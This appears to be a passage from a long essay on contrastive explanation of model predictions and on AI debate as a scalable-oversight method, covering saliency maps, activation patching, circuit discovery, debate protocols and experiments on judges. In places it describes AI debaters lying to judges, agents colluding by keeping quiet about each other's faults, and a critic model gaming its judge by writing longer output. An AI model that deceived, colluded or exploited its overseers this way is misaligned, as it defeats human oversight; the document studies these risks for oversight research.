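Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, list the foils used in earlier work to explain image classifiers: all other classes together, any one other class, the class with the second-highest probability, a class the user picks, and the prediction of a smaller model. Their own method uses two comparisons in sequence.

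Given a picture of several instruments, a classifier's top answers are cello (84%), acoustic guitar (8%), banjo (4%), violin (2%) and electric guitar (1%). Cello and violin are rival names for the object on the right, and the other three are rival names for the object on the left. A contrastive method first compares the two groups, which shows that the right-hand side of the picture supports "cello or violin". It then compares the answers within each group. Between cello and violin, the broad bottom of the instrument's body favours cello, and the middle of the strings favours violin.

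Xie and colleagues form the groups by running the classifier on its training images and noting which labels often appear together among the top answers. They find the evidence for a group by computing a map of the pixels that support it, subtracting the map for all other groups, and setting negative values to zero. They then delete the highlighted pixels and check whether one answer loses probability to its rivals. On 10,000 images, the two-stage maps did better on this test than both separate maps for each answer and maps that contrasted each answer with all the others at once.

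Making the comparison in two stages partly solves the cancellation problem. The first stage compares a group containing database overload and network fault with a group containing the certificate. Xie and colleagues score a group by adding up e to the power of each member's logit and taking the logarithm. The timestamp raises the first group's score by exactly 4 and the second group's by 0, so the engineer can see its effect in this stage. In the second stage, which compares database overload with network fault, the timestamp cancels and the engineer sees that the affected service put the database ahead.

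But the groups reflect what a model habitually confuses, and a misreading may occur in only one log. It can link answers that seldom appear together, and then the method has no reason to group them. The method also has to consider the right answer. Xie and colleagues keep at most five answers, and fewer if those account for more than 95% of the probability. In the outage example the top two answers have 91%, so the method keeps the certificate. If the error code had given the certificate one point less, the top two would have had 96% and the method would have dropped it, even though the certificate would still have won without the misread timestamp.

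### Changing the input

So far we have kept the input fixed and asked why it led to P rather than Q. We can instead look for a counterfactual input, a changed version that would yield Q. If the engineer corrects the time of the failed connections from 00:50 to 01:50, both leading diagnoses lose 4 points and the model answers "expired certificate". This edit is small and easy to check, and it shows where the mistake is.

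The choice of target answer again affects which edits work. If the engineer asks what would make the model answer "network fault", changing the time won't work, because the database keeps its one-point lead, but adding a log entry about lost data packets might. An engineer who tries only edits of this kind could learn a good deal about how the model tells database faults from network faults without ever testing the effect of the time.

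Jacovi and colleagues used counterfactual inputs when their method for deleting information gave unclear results. Models often predict contradiction when a sentence contains a word such as "no". Two of the researchers rewrote sentences by hand to include a negation without changing the meaning, and compared the predictions before and after. The negation favoured "contradiction" over "entailment" by 0.195 on their measure, and over "neutral" by 0.051. Rewriting by hand keeps the sentences natural, but someone must first suspect that negation affects the predictions.

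A critic can remove each feature in turn and check whether the top answer changes, without first suspecting a particular error or choosing a foil. Without the error code, database overload still ranks first. Without the affected service, it ties with the network fault. Without the timestamp, the certificate explanation ranks first and becomes the foil. The test would miss a misreading supported by two log entries, because removing one would leave the other in place. A changed answer doesn't prove a mistake, because removing good evidence can also overturn a correct answer.

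### Copying values from a contrasting prompt

Researchers use activation patching to find the parts of a network that affect an answer. They run the model on two prompts, copy one part's internal values from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives an example with antonyms. The clean prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then asks for the partner of "clean". The corrupted prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", which removes the pattern. If copying values from the clean run makes "dirty" more likely in the corrupted run, the part that produced them helps the model find antonyms.

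The two prompts in a contrast should match in everything except the information under study. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps format and length the same and changes only a fact or a rule, so the researcher can attribute any change in the output to that fact or rule.

This careful matching introduces a second kind of cancellation. Suppose an engineer compares two logs to find out how the model diagnoses outages. One log shows a long queue of queries and the other shows lost packets, but in both the connections fail at 00:50. Whatever part of the model interprets the time will do much the same in both runs, so copying its values from one run to the other will change nothing, and the engineer will miss it. To find it, the engineer needs a pair of logs that differ in the time and must measure the gap between two answers that depend on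 the time. The gap between "database" and "network" would not change even with a good pair of logs.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, guards against an extreme version of this problem. It can generate contrasting prompts automatically, but some of its edits, such as paraphrases, do not change the correct answer. The search depends on a difference between the two answers, so the toolkit warns the user or stops when there is none. It cannot warn about a mistake shared by both sides of a pair whose answers differ.

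Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, the small part of the network that carries out a given task. The circuit they find depends on what they substitute for the original values. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes two common choices, the value from a contrasting prompt and the average value over many inputs. The average may be a value that the model never produces, just as the average of the points on a circle lies at its centre.

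*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) compares circuits found in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using average values with circuits found using values from a contrasting prompt, with the other settings unchanged. Of the connections found in either circuit for comparing years, 57% were in both. For subject-verb agreement, the figure was 96%. In both tasks the two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, so that test gives no reason to prefer either one. In GPT-2, the researchers made contrasting inputs by adding random noise, and the connections they found changed with the amount of noise. They recommend varying the contrast and reporting what changes.

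*CircuitSteer* (2026) isolates the effect of the contrasting prompts more cleanly by holding the target prompts fixed in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and changing only the prompts they are compared with. In a task about toxic text, replacing the original contrast with ordinary web text reduced the overlap between connections to 7%. Yet the directions the method then used to steer the model remained fairly similar, as did the resulting behaviour. A second task, on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), used multiple-choice questions as target prompts. Contrasting them with running text eliminated the effect, because the method could no longer separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format.

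A circuit can also stay much the same when the task changes slightly. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how protein models fill in a missing amino acid by looking at another copy of the same segment. To make contrasting inputs, the researchers replaced each amino acid in the other copy with the one that evolution most readily substitutes for it. They looked for the circuits used on artificial sequences, natural proteins with identical copies, and natural proteins whose copies differ in places. The three circuits overlapped heavily, and the one for differing copies also worked on the other two kinds of sequence. But all three searches used the same kind of contrast, so the agreement is weak evidence about what a different contrast would find. The researchers also studied only cases that the model got right, while finding mistakes requires studying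 the cases it got wrong.

Some of the instability has nothing to do with the foil. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of only 56% when they only resampled the data. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) counts the choice of contrasting inputs as one of eight reasonable decisions behind a circuit, along with others such as the size limit and the wording of prompts. Circuits varied across these decisions, though less than random circuits of the same size (0.27 against 0.42 on the paper's measure of instability). The choice of contrasting prompt can clearly change which components a search finds, but it is much less clear how often it changes the account of what the model is doing. A critic would be unwise to rest a case on one circuit from one pair of prompts.

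### What a critic could do with such readings

If a critic could tell the judge that the model's preference for database overload over an expired certificate rests on the log entry at 00:50, the judge could check that line and read much less of the input. In the tasks with tools that Tan and colleagues analysed, inputs averaged about 12,000 tokens.

However, the reading may point to the wrong line. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines cases in which a model copied the correct answer from its prompt, but the answer was not among the five words an explanation ranked highest. The explanations instead favoured common words, descriptions near the answer, or the wording of the question. The cases were chosen because the explanation had failed, so they don't show how often this happens. But because it can happen, a critic should test a highlighted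 line by changing it before accusing the model of relying on it.

Even an accurate reading shows only that the model relied on the entry, not that the model misread it. If the log had used local time, the entry would have been good evidence and could have contributed the same 4 points. The critic still has to know or find out which clock the log uses. Researchers have separate probes to test whether a model internally represents a statement as true.

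The critic also has to think of the certificate, or at least try answers further down the list. Trying further down works in the outage story, where the true answer is third. But in the fault-diagnosis experiments of Riddell and colleagues, the list of three often didn't include the right component. And if a faulty monitor raised the alarm and the website never went down, comparing causes won't help, since they all explain an outage that didn't happen. The critic would have to use "there was no outage" as the foil.

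When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a contrast measured at the final answer may miss where the error began. Suppose the model misreads the log, writes "the connections failed ten minutes before the outage", and later answers "database overload". A contrast with the certificate may lead back only to that sentence, which the answer does depend on, and not to the misreading that produced it. Tan and colleagues deal with this by starting from the first wrong token, which they could locate only with the help of four other models and human checkers. Their method still compares single tokens, and they leave errors that build up over several steps to future work.

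## Debate in which the opponent names the rival answer

Someone who reads a model's internal values has to supply the foil. In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the opponent supplies it and can win by choosing one that beats the first answer. The game runs as follows:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
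4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

Debate is a training method. Once the agents have learned to debate well, a user can take an agent's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

Each agent chooses its own answer, so neither has to lie. An agent that agrees with its opponent can give the same answer and try to argue for it better. Later experiments often removed this freedom. In the "open debate" in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, for example, one debater chooses between two given answers and its opponent must argue for the other.

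### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two agents, Alice and Bob, who debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. The judge can't tell from this whether somewhere else would be better. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

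The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge feeling sure isn't enough to end it, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service. The agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing every relevant fact, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence of how the others would have gone.

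Suppose that the judge can rank any two destinations correctly and that Bob can name any destination he likes. Alice's answer A is then safe only if

for every B, A is at least as good as B.

Only the best destination, or any tied for best, passes this test. If Alice opens with anything else, Bob names something better and wins. Alice should therefore open with the best destination, even though the judge never compares more than two.

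Fixing B in advance tests only one instance of that claim. Say there are 1,000 destinations and Alaska is the 40th best. Alaska would look like a poor answer next to 39 of its rivals and a good one next to the other 960. An experimenter who picks the rival at random will pick one of the 39 about 4% of the time. Bob needs to know only one of them, and he has a strong incentive to look for it.

Irving and colleagues write the general form as ∃x∀y H(q, x, y), which means there is an x that Alice can choose such that, for every reply y from Bob, the judge H decides question q in her favour. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". They prove that if the number of rounds may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, perfect players can lead a judge with limited computing time to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer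 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They acknowledge that the proof is an analogy for debates with human judges.

Two rounds are enough for the holiday question because Bob searches for the rival destination. Irving and colleagues compare this with amplification, a related scheme in which a person splits a question into sub-questions for a model to answer. In amplification, finding the best destination takes a tree of comparisons whose depth grows logarithmically with the number of destinations, reaching about ten levels for 1,000 destinations.

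*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) sets out a formal model in which the debaters choose their answers at the same time. In a variant, one debater hears the other's answer first, as when Bob hears "Alaska" before he says "Bali". With a perfect judge and perfect players, the best answer is the safe choice in both versions. The order matters more when players make mistakes, because once Bob has heard "Alaska", he only needs to find something better than Alaska instead of guessing what is best overall.

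### Why an agent may not change its answer

Suppose Alice hears about Bali and says, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Bob should then win, according to Irving and colleagues, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. This holds even if Hawaii is better than both, because by opening with Alaska, Alice claimed that nothing beats it. If she could switch to Hawaii, Bob would have to start again, and she would have less reason to open with her best answer.

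The rule can discourage debaters from raising the correct answer. Suppose Alice blames a website outage on database overload, Bob blames a network fault, and Alice then notices that the expired certificate is the true cause. She can't win by switching to it, and Bob won't mention it because it refutes his answer too. The discovery helps only if training teaches Alice to open with the certificate next time. A win for Bob also doesn't establish that his own answer is the best one. If Alice proposes Alaska as a destination and Bob wins with Bali, the result shows only that Alaska is not the best choice.

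Carro and colleagues likewise tell their debaters not to concede or abandon their statements. But the debaters don't choose those statements, so they can't learn from the rule to open with better ones.

### What Bob and the judge must be able to do

The argument about Alaska works only if Bob can find a better answer when one exists, Bob benefits from naming it, and the judge ranks the two answers correctly.

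If Bob can't find the better answer, a wrong answer survives. In the outage debate, Bob may think only of overloaded software and broken links. He names the network fault, Alice defends database overload well, and she wins. Her win shows only that her answer is at least as good as every rival Bob could think of, not every possible rival. Irving and colleagues worry that a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute, and they suggest running both roles on the same model. This makes the agents equally strong, but both may still fail to think of the certificate. They also suggest letting each agent see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute, but would not help when neither agent has thought of the better answer.

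If Bob doesn't gain by naming the better answer, he may keep it to himself. Kovařík and Carey point out that if both agents earn a reward whenever both answers look good, each has a reason to stay quiet about the other's faults. The zero-sum rule removes this reason when there are two agents, but competition among more than two can still fail. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models agents that know the truth and want the human to choose their answer, but slightly prefer the human to be wrong. There are two possible answers, and the true one is slightly easier to support. The agents answer in turn, and if they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. With two agents, both tell the truth, but with three, all give the false answer, because an agent that named the true one would face two others producing evidence against it. The same happens with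 any odd number of agents.

The judge's ranking matters just as much. Suppose Bob does name the certificate, but the judge has misread the timestamp in the same way the model did, and so prefers database overload. Bob loses even though he named the true cause, and if this happens often in training, he will learn to name something else.

Longer debates are supposed to help here. Bob can reply that the log uses universal time, and the judge then has to settle only that narrower point. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Bob's case may also rest on a premise that both agents accept and the judge doesn't. Models can also learn to exploit other weaknesses in a judge during training. Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs without a word limit, their critic came to write much longer output and won on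 almost every problem, because the judge favoured length.

Even a judge who reasons perfectly may not hear enough to pick the true answer. Kovařík and Carey treat the choice of answers as a game. For each pair of answers, they consider which side would win if both argued as well as they could, and then ask which answer does best overall. The debate is only as accurate as this most persuasive answer, which need not be true. Suppose a claim is true only if ten separate facts all hold, and each debater may present just nine. The debater defending the claim would have to present all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid presenting any of them. The false answer can then win even though neither debater has lied and the judge has weighed every fact correctly.

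A judge's preferences can also be circular. If a judge prefers database to network, network to certificate and certificate to database, every answer loses to one of the others, so whoever answers second can always win. If the agents answer at the same time, their best strategy is to pick one of the three at random, so each gives the true answer only a third of the time.

Sometimes the judge can't rank the two answers. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward this admission of ignorance if she can defend it. Bob could defeat her claim only by showing an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. But if the judge rewards admissions of ignorance too readily, every debate will end with one.

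### Recognising a digit from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tried a small version of the game on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits drawn in white on black. Only the players see the whole image. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. They can't lie about a pixel and may reveal only pixels that are not black. The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels.

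One player always argues for the true digit, and the other has to lie. In the main version, the liar names a false digit before either player reveals a pixel, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits has the higher logit. In the version without commitment, the judge considers all ten digits, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar.

A search program, not a trained player, chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 ways the game might continue and checking the judge's scores, so the results approximate skilled play against this particular judge. In the version with commitment, the program played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about a digit, and the liar won the image if any of them worked. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers averaged three runs of each game.

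| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's wins, liar may change its claim | Honest player's wins, liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment accounts for about two thirds of the improvement with four pixels and about half with six. The liar needs a false digit to outscore the true one at the end. Without commitment, it can wait to see which false digit the pixels favour, but commitment makes it choose at the start, so the honest player knows which digit to argue against. To show that a digit is a 4 and not a 9, the honest player can look for pixels that separate the two, which is easier than ruling out all nine false digits with the same few pixels.

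The percentages for random pixels come from a choice among ten digits, and those for commitment come from a choice between two. To win an image, the honest player has to beat all nine wrong digits, each in its own game, so the two-way choice shouldn't make debate look better than it is. The 88.9% figure is therefore close to a direct measurement of the claim "for every B, A is at least as good as B" on a problem small enough to try every B.

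The table averages over who moves first, but the order affects the result. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With commitment, it won 83.8% and 86.7% of the time. Kovařík and Carey later proposed that if reversing the order of argument changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By that test, commitment helps a good deal here, because it cuts the gap between moving first and moving second from 17 percentage points to 3.

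The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread more evenly. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rule against revealing black pixels made these lies easier. Much of a 5 also fits inside an 8, so a white pixel from the 5 often supports both answers. A black pixel where the 8 would have a stroke would rule out the 8, but the honest player may not show it to the judge, even though the opponent has named a definite rival and the honest player knows the truth.

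A more serious limit of the experiment is that one player held the true answer in every game, so coverage, the share of questions for which the judge gets to consider the true answer, was 100%. Irving and colleagues assigned the roles deliberately, arguing that if honesty wins against any lie, agents that learn to play optimally will become honest. But an agent has to know the true answer before it can win by giving it. If both players had been free to choose their answers, they might have argued over whether a picture of a 5 showed a 3 or an 8, and the judge would have been wrong whichever pixels it saw. If one of the players had named the true digit for only 70% of the images, and the honest player had won those games at the same rate of 88.9%, the judge would have been right about 62% of the time.

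The game therefore measures how well a player who knows the truth can refute false rivals, not whether an opponent can discover an answer that nobody has mentioned. An opponent could try all ten digits, but nobody has a complete list of the things that can take a website down.

### Disputes about the parts of an argument

Recent debate theory mostly deals with disputes in which the opponent, Bob, doesn't have to name a rival answer. The other debater, Alice, gives an answer and breaks her case for it into component claims, and the debate turns to one of those claims.

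The idea goes back to the 2018 proposal. To check how many primes are below some huge number, the judge asks Alice for the total and for the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge needs to read in such games. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to learn which step Bob means and 3 to check it.

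These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. But to identify the interval that contains a factor, he would have to find one, and there is no known efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer, so he can't defend his correct answer. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in experiments before anyone had a theory of it.

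*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that part in turn. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, provided she got its direction right. Suppose she has hidden one false claim among 20, and neither of them can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 5% chance of being false. Whichever claim she picks, he will probably be off by only 5 percentage points, and by a quarter of a point if she hides a false claim the same way when she splits that one, so she gains almost nothing from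 the obfuscation.

An honest Alice can count on winning only if she can answer every component question correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. This definition, from July 2026, corrects an earlier one that had led to an error in the main theorem. Because of the stability requirement, correct arguments that depend on every detail can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones of the same form. Against a dishonest Alice, Bob is sure to do well only on average over many questions, with a strategy that depends on hers.

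Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with a simpler game. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he draws one part at random, and the debate continues with that part. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support some assumption, and says that two thirds do. If most don't, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of drawing one of those. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob can object.

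If the sensitivity is at most ρ at every step and the debate goes d levels deep, a single run exposes a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that probability is 1 in 64, and about 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching Alice. If each claim has 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Their guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. The guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can find a way to split her claim that isn't too sensitive, and that the human's verdict at the end is correct.

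In the outage case, a dispute over the parts of Alice's argument could reach the error that a debate between database and network misses. Suppose Alice rests her diagnosis on three claims: that the connections failed before the outage, that the queue of queries was long, and that these two facts together point to the database. The conclusion needs all three, so its sensitivity is 3, and if Bob picks a claim at random, he has a one in three chance of picking the one about the connections, even if he doesn't know which clock the log uses. But the human then has to judge that claim, and a human who reads 00:50 as local time will call it true. Alice could also split her argument into claims that never mention the time.

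Some claims are better suited to an opponent who names a rival. "Alaska is at least as good as every other destination" splits into 999 comparisons, and a single better destination overturns it. Its sensitivity is 999, so under a strict limit on sensitivity Alice would lose even if Alaska were the best, unless she found another way to argue for it. Without the limit, a Bob who picked comparisons at random would find a single better destination once in 999 tries, while a Bob who already knew that Bali was better could name it immediately.

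## Debate against the runner-up or another preset answer

An overseer can choose the rival answer before the debate starts instead of leaving an opponent to look for one. The model's runner-up takes the least work to obtain, because the model has already produced it. A debate against the runner-up can replace a wrong answer with the right one only if the runner-up is right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its top answer is right on 70 of them, its runner-up on 12 and a lower-ranked answer on 10. On the other 8, none of its candidates is right. If the top two answers debate, coverage is 82%, so a judge who never makes a mistake gets 82 questions right. The debate cannot correct 18 of the model's 30 errors, however well the two sides argue.

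Real judges make mistakes. If the judge picks the true answer in a fraction *a* of the pairs that contain it, the debate yields 82*a* right answers, compared with 70 from accepting the top answer without a debate. The debate therefore helps only if *a* is above 70/82, or about 85%. A judge who is right on 80% of those pairs gets only about 66 questions right.

The bar is this high because the top answer is usually right, so the judge has many more chances to overturn a right answer than to correct a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) calls a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. In the example, at most 12 rescues are possible, and a judge who makes all of them but also overturns 12 of the 70 right answers leaves accuracy unchanged.

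### How often the second choice is right

In the example, the runner-up is right on 12 of the 30 errors, or 40%, which is probably an overestimate. Ma and Zhang gave 150 questions from mathematics competitions to three open-weight reasoning models, sampled 16 responses to each question and took the most common answer. That answer was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 responses 87.7% of the time. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one was present in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The runner-up is one of the other answers, so it can't have been right more often than that.

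Other measurements are lower. Reasoning models often produce more solutions after their first. According to *FoE* (2026), when the first solution is wrong, on average 75% to 83% of the later ones are wrong too, depending on the model and task. In the fault-diagnosis tests of Riddell and colleagues, when the model's first hypothesis was wrong, its second or third was right a quarter of the time on the easier system and about a sixth of the time on the harder one. Pressing a model for another answer may just produce a guess. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), weak models that had done badly on a five-option physics question mostly rose to about one in five correct on their second attempt, the rate expected from chance.

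None of these figures is for the runner-up alone, but 20% looks more realistic than 40%. At 20%, a perfect judge would reach 76 right answers instead of 82, and an imperfect judge would have to choose correctly in more than 92% of the pairs that contain the right answer to do better than no debate.

There may be no clear runner-up. Ma and Zhang drew eight more responses from the same model and checked whether at least five agreed. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses agreed on a different answer only 4.5% of the time. They agreed on the same wrong answer 31% of the time, and 60% of the time they split with no winner. An overseer who takes the second most common answer from such a split may be choosing one that only a single response gave.

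A judge who knows which answer the model preferred can avoid overturning some correct answers by demanding strong evidence for the alternative. In the example, the top answer is right about six times as often as the runner-up, so the evidence for the runner-up should outweigh odds of six to one. Ma and Zhang tried a similar rule. They had the models write eight programs to compute the answer, and replaced the original vote only if enough of the programs agreed on a different answer. Raising the requirement from five programs to six eliminated regressions, which had been 0.67 per 100 cases, and lowered rescues only from 2.81 to 2.59. Stricter rules did not always help, and at the strictest settings the results depended on a handful of questions.

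### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen raised the problem of coverage in 1989 as an objection to inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. The available hypotheses may all be false (a "bad lot"), in which case the best of them is false too. A judge can therefore compare the hypotheses correctly and still accept a false one, as in the debate between database overload and a network fault.

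To conclude that the best of several hypotheses is probably true, we need a reason to think that the truth is among them. One defence of inference to the best explanation is that it usually works. *There are No Bad Lots* (2024) points out that this would require the hypotheses people come up with to usually include the truth. Van Fraassen thought this would be a kind of privilege that humans have little reason to claim.

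Lipton restated the argument with two premises, that scientists are very reliable at ranking the theories they have and that they have no special knack for including the true theory among them. He replies that these premises conflict. Ranking theories well takes background theories, such as those about how the instruments work and which results count as evidence. If these were mostly false, the rankings would be unreliable. But scientists chose the background theories by the same method, as the best of the theories available at the time. So if the rankings are reliable now, many of those earlier sets of theories must have included one close to the truth, which contradicts the second premise.

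*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* argues that the best-known attempts to defend inference to the best explanation as it stands do not answer the objection, and that its defenders should change the rule instead. Lipton and others, for example, have suggested accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough in its own right. A debate judge following that rule could reject both answers.

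Lipton's reply is also weaker for debates than for science. It concerns people who come up with theories and rank them. In a debate, the judge ranks the answers, but a model or an experimenter supplies them. A judge with excellent background knowledge may still receive two wrong answers from a model that misread the log, and the judge's reliability doesn't make that less likely.

We can measure how often a model's candidate answers include the correct one by testing it on questions with known answers, which van Fraassen couldn't do for science as a whole. In Ma and Zhang's tests, about 88% of the sets of candidates included the correct answer, which supports Lipton's optimism. But the share falls to 43% when the favourite is wrong, and those are the only cases in which a debate can improve on the favourite. An overseer who relies on the 88% average will therefore overestimate how often debate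 can correct a wrong favourite.

### How experimenters choose the wrong answer

Most debate experiments avoid bad lots by making sure one of the two answers is true. Researchers have chosen the false one in different ways.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. They paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one, and kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous. With debate, model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debaters' help.

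*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covers nine sets of questions, including the same reading test. When a question had several options, the researchers paired the correct answer with a random wrong one. One set consists of yes/no questions, so the alternative is the complement. In a set of logic puzzles, the wrong answers are altered versions of the correct ones. An average over the nine sets therefore mixes several kinds of alternative.

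The choice of wrong option can change a judge's accuracy before any debate takes place. In a made-up example, a question has four options, and the judge can see that two of the wrong ones are absurd but can't decide between the correct answer and the best distractor. If the experimenter offers the correct answer and the best distractor, the judge has to guess and is right 50% of the time. If the experimenter pairs the correct answer with a wrong option picked at random, that option is absurd in two cases out of three, and the same judge, knowing nothing more, is right 83% of the time overall.

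An absurd alternative is also hard to defend in a debate, which makes the honest debater's job easier. So a random wrong option makes debate look better by raising the judge's final score, but it makes the improvement look smaller by raising the judge's starting score. Subtracting the starting score from the final score doesn't undo both effects.

This makes it hard to say why the two studies differ. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge clearly more accurate. The later study found a smaller and less consistent effect, and when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than the judge alone. Its researchers suggest that the earlier finding may not carry over reliably to other tasks. That may be true, but the studies also used different models, ways of selecting arguments and wrong answers. Testing the same debaters and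 judges on the same questions with both kinds of wrong answer would show how much the choice of alternative contributes.

Neither method necessarily picks the model's own runner-up. The best distractor may appeal to human readers more than to a model, and a random option may appeal to neither. An overseer also can't assume that these scores apply to the example of 100 questions. If they did, the model judges' 76% would be well short of the 85% needed to beat no debate, and the human judges' 88% would add only about two right answers.

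Supplying the true answer also gives the debaters and the judge a hint that they often wouldn't have in practice, which can change how well they do. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) took questions that small models had answered wrongly in their own words and asked them again as multiple choice. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters consistently chose the right option for 52% to 60% of these questions, while a model with 1 billion parameters did so for only 6%. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots scored 11 to 21 percentage points higher on questions about the news when they were given options, and the strongest models lost least when the options were removed.

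### When one side picks its answer

Assigning the true answer to one debater doesn't show what happens when a model argues for something it got wrong. The open debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* comes closer. The debater that chooses, called the protagonist, takes the answer the same model would have given on its own, and its opponent is called the antagonist. The researchers reused existing debates, marking as protagonist whichever debater had happened to receive the model's preferred answer.

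The protagonist was right on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the text questions without a hidden source and 71% of the questions with images. Each question had only two options, so whenever the protagonist was wrong, the antagonist had the correct answer. Letting the protagonist choose its answer therefore didn't reduce coverage, though it would have with more options. Suppose the protagonist is right on 84 of 100 four-option questions, and the antagonist is assigned one of the other three options at random. The antagonist then has the correct answer on only about 5 of the 16 questions the protagonist got wrong, and coverage falls from 100% to 89%.

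The researchers compared open debate with open consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong answer and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. This is encouraging for training, because accepting wrong answers would reinforce a model's mistakes.

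Debate didn't always make the judge more accurate overall, though. On the reading questions, accuracy was higher with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did worse in debate. Part of the explanation is that regressions cancel out rescues. If a model is right on 84 of 100 questions and the antagonist's arguments rescue half of the other 16, the benefit is gone once the judge rejects 8 of the 84 right answers.

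These results are the best case for a preset alternative, because the antagonist never has to defend one wrong answer against another. The researchers suggest letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one. That would be closer to the original debate game, but both debaters could be wrong.

### Two experts who disagree

The rival answer can also come from a second model. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models answer difficult multiple-choice questions independently, and used their answers as the rivals when they differed. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker models acted as judges.

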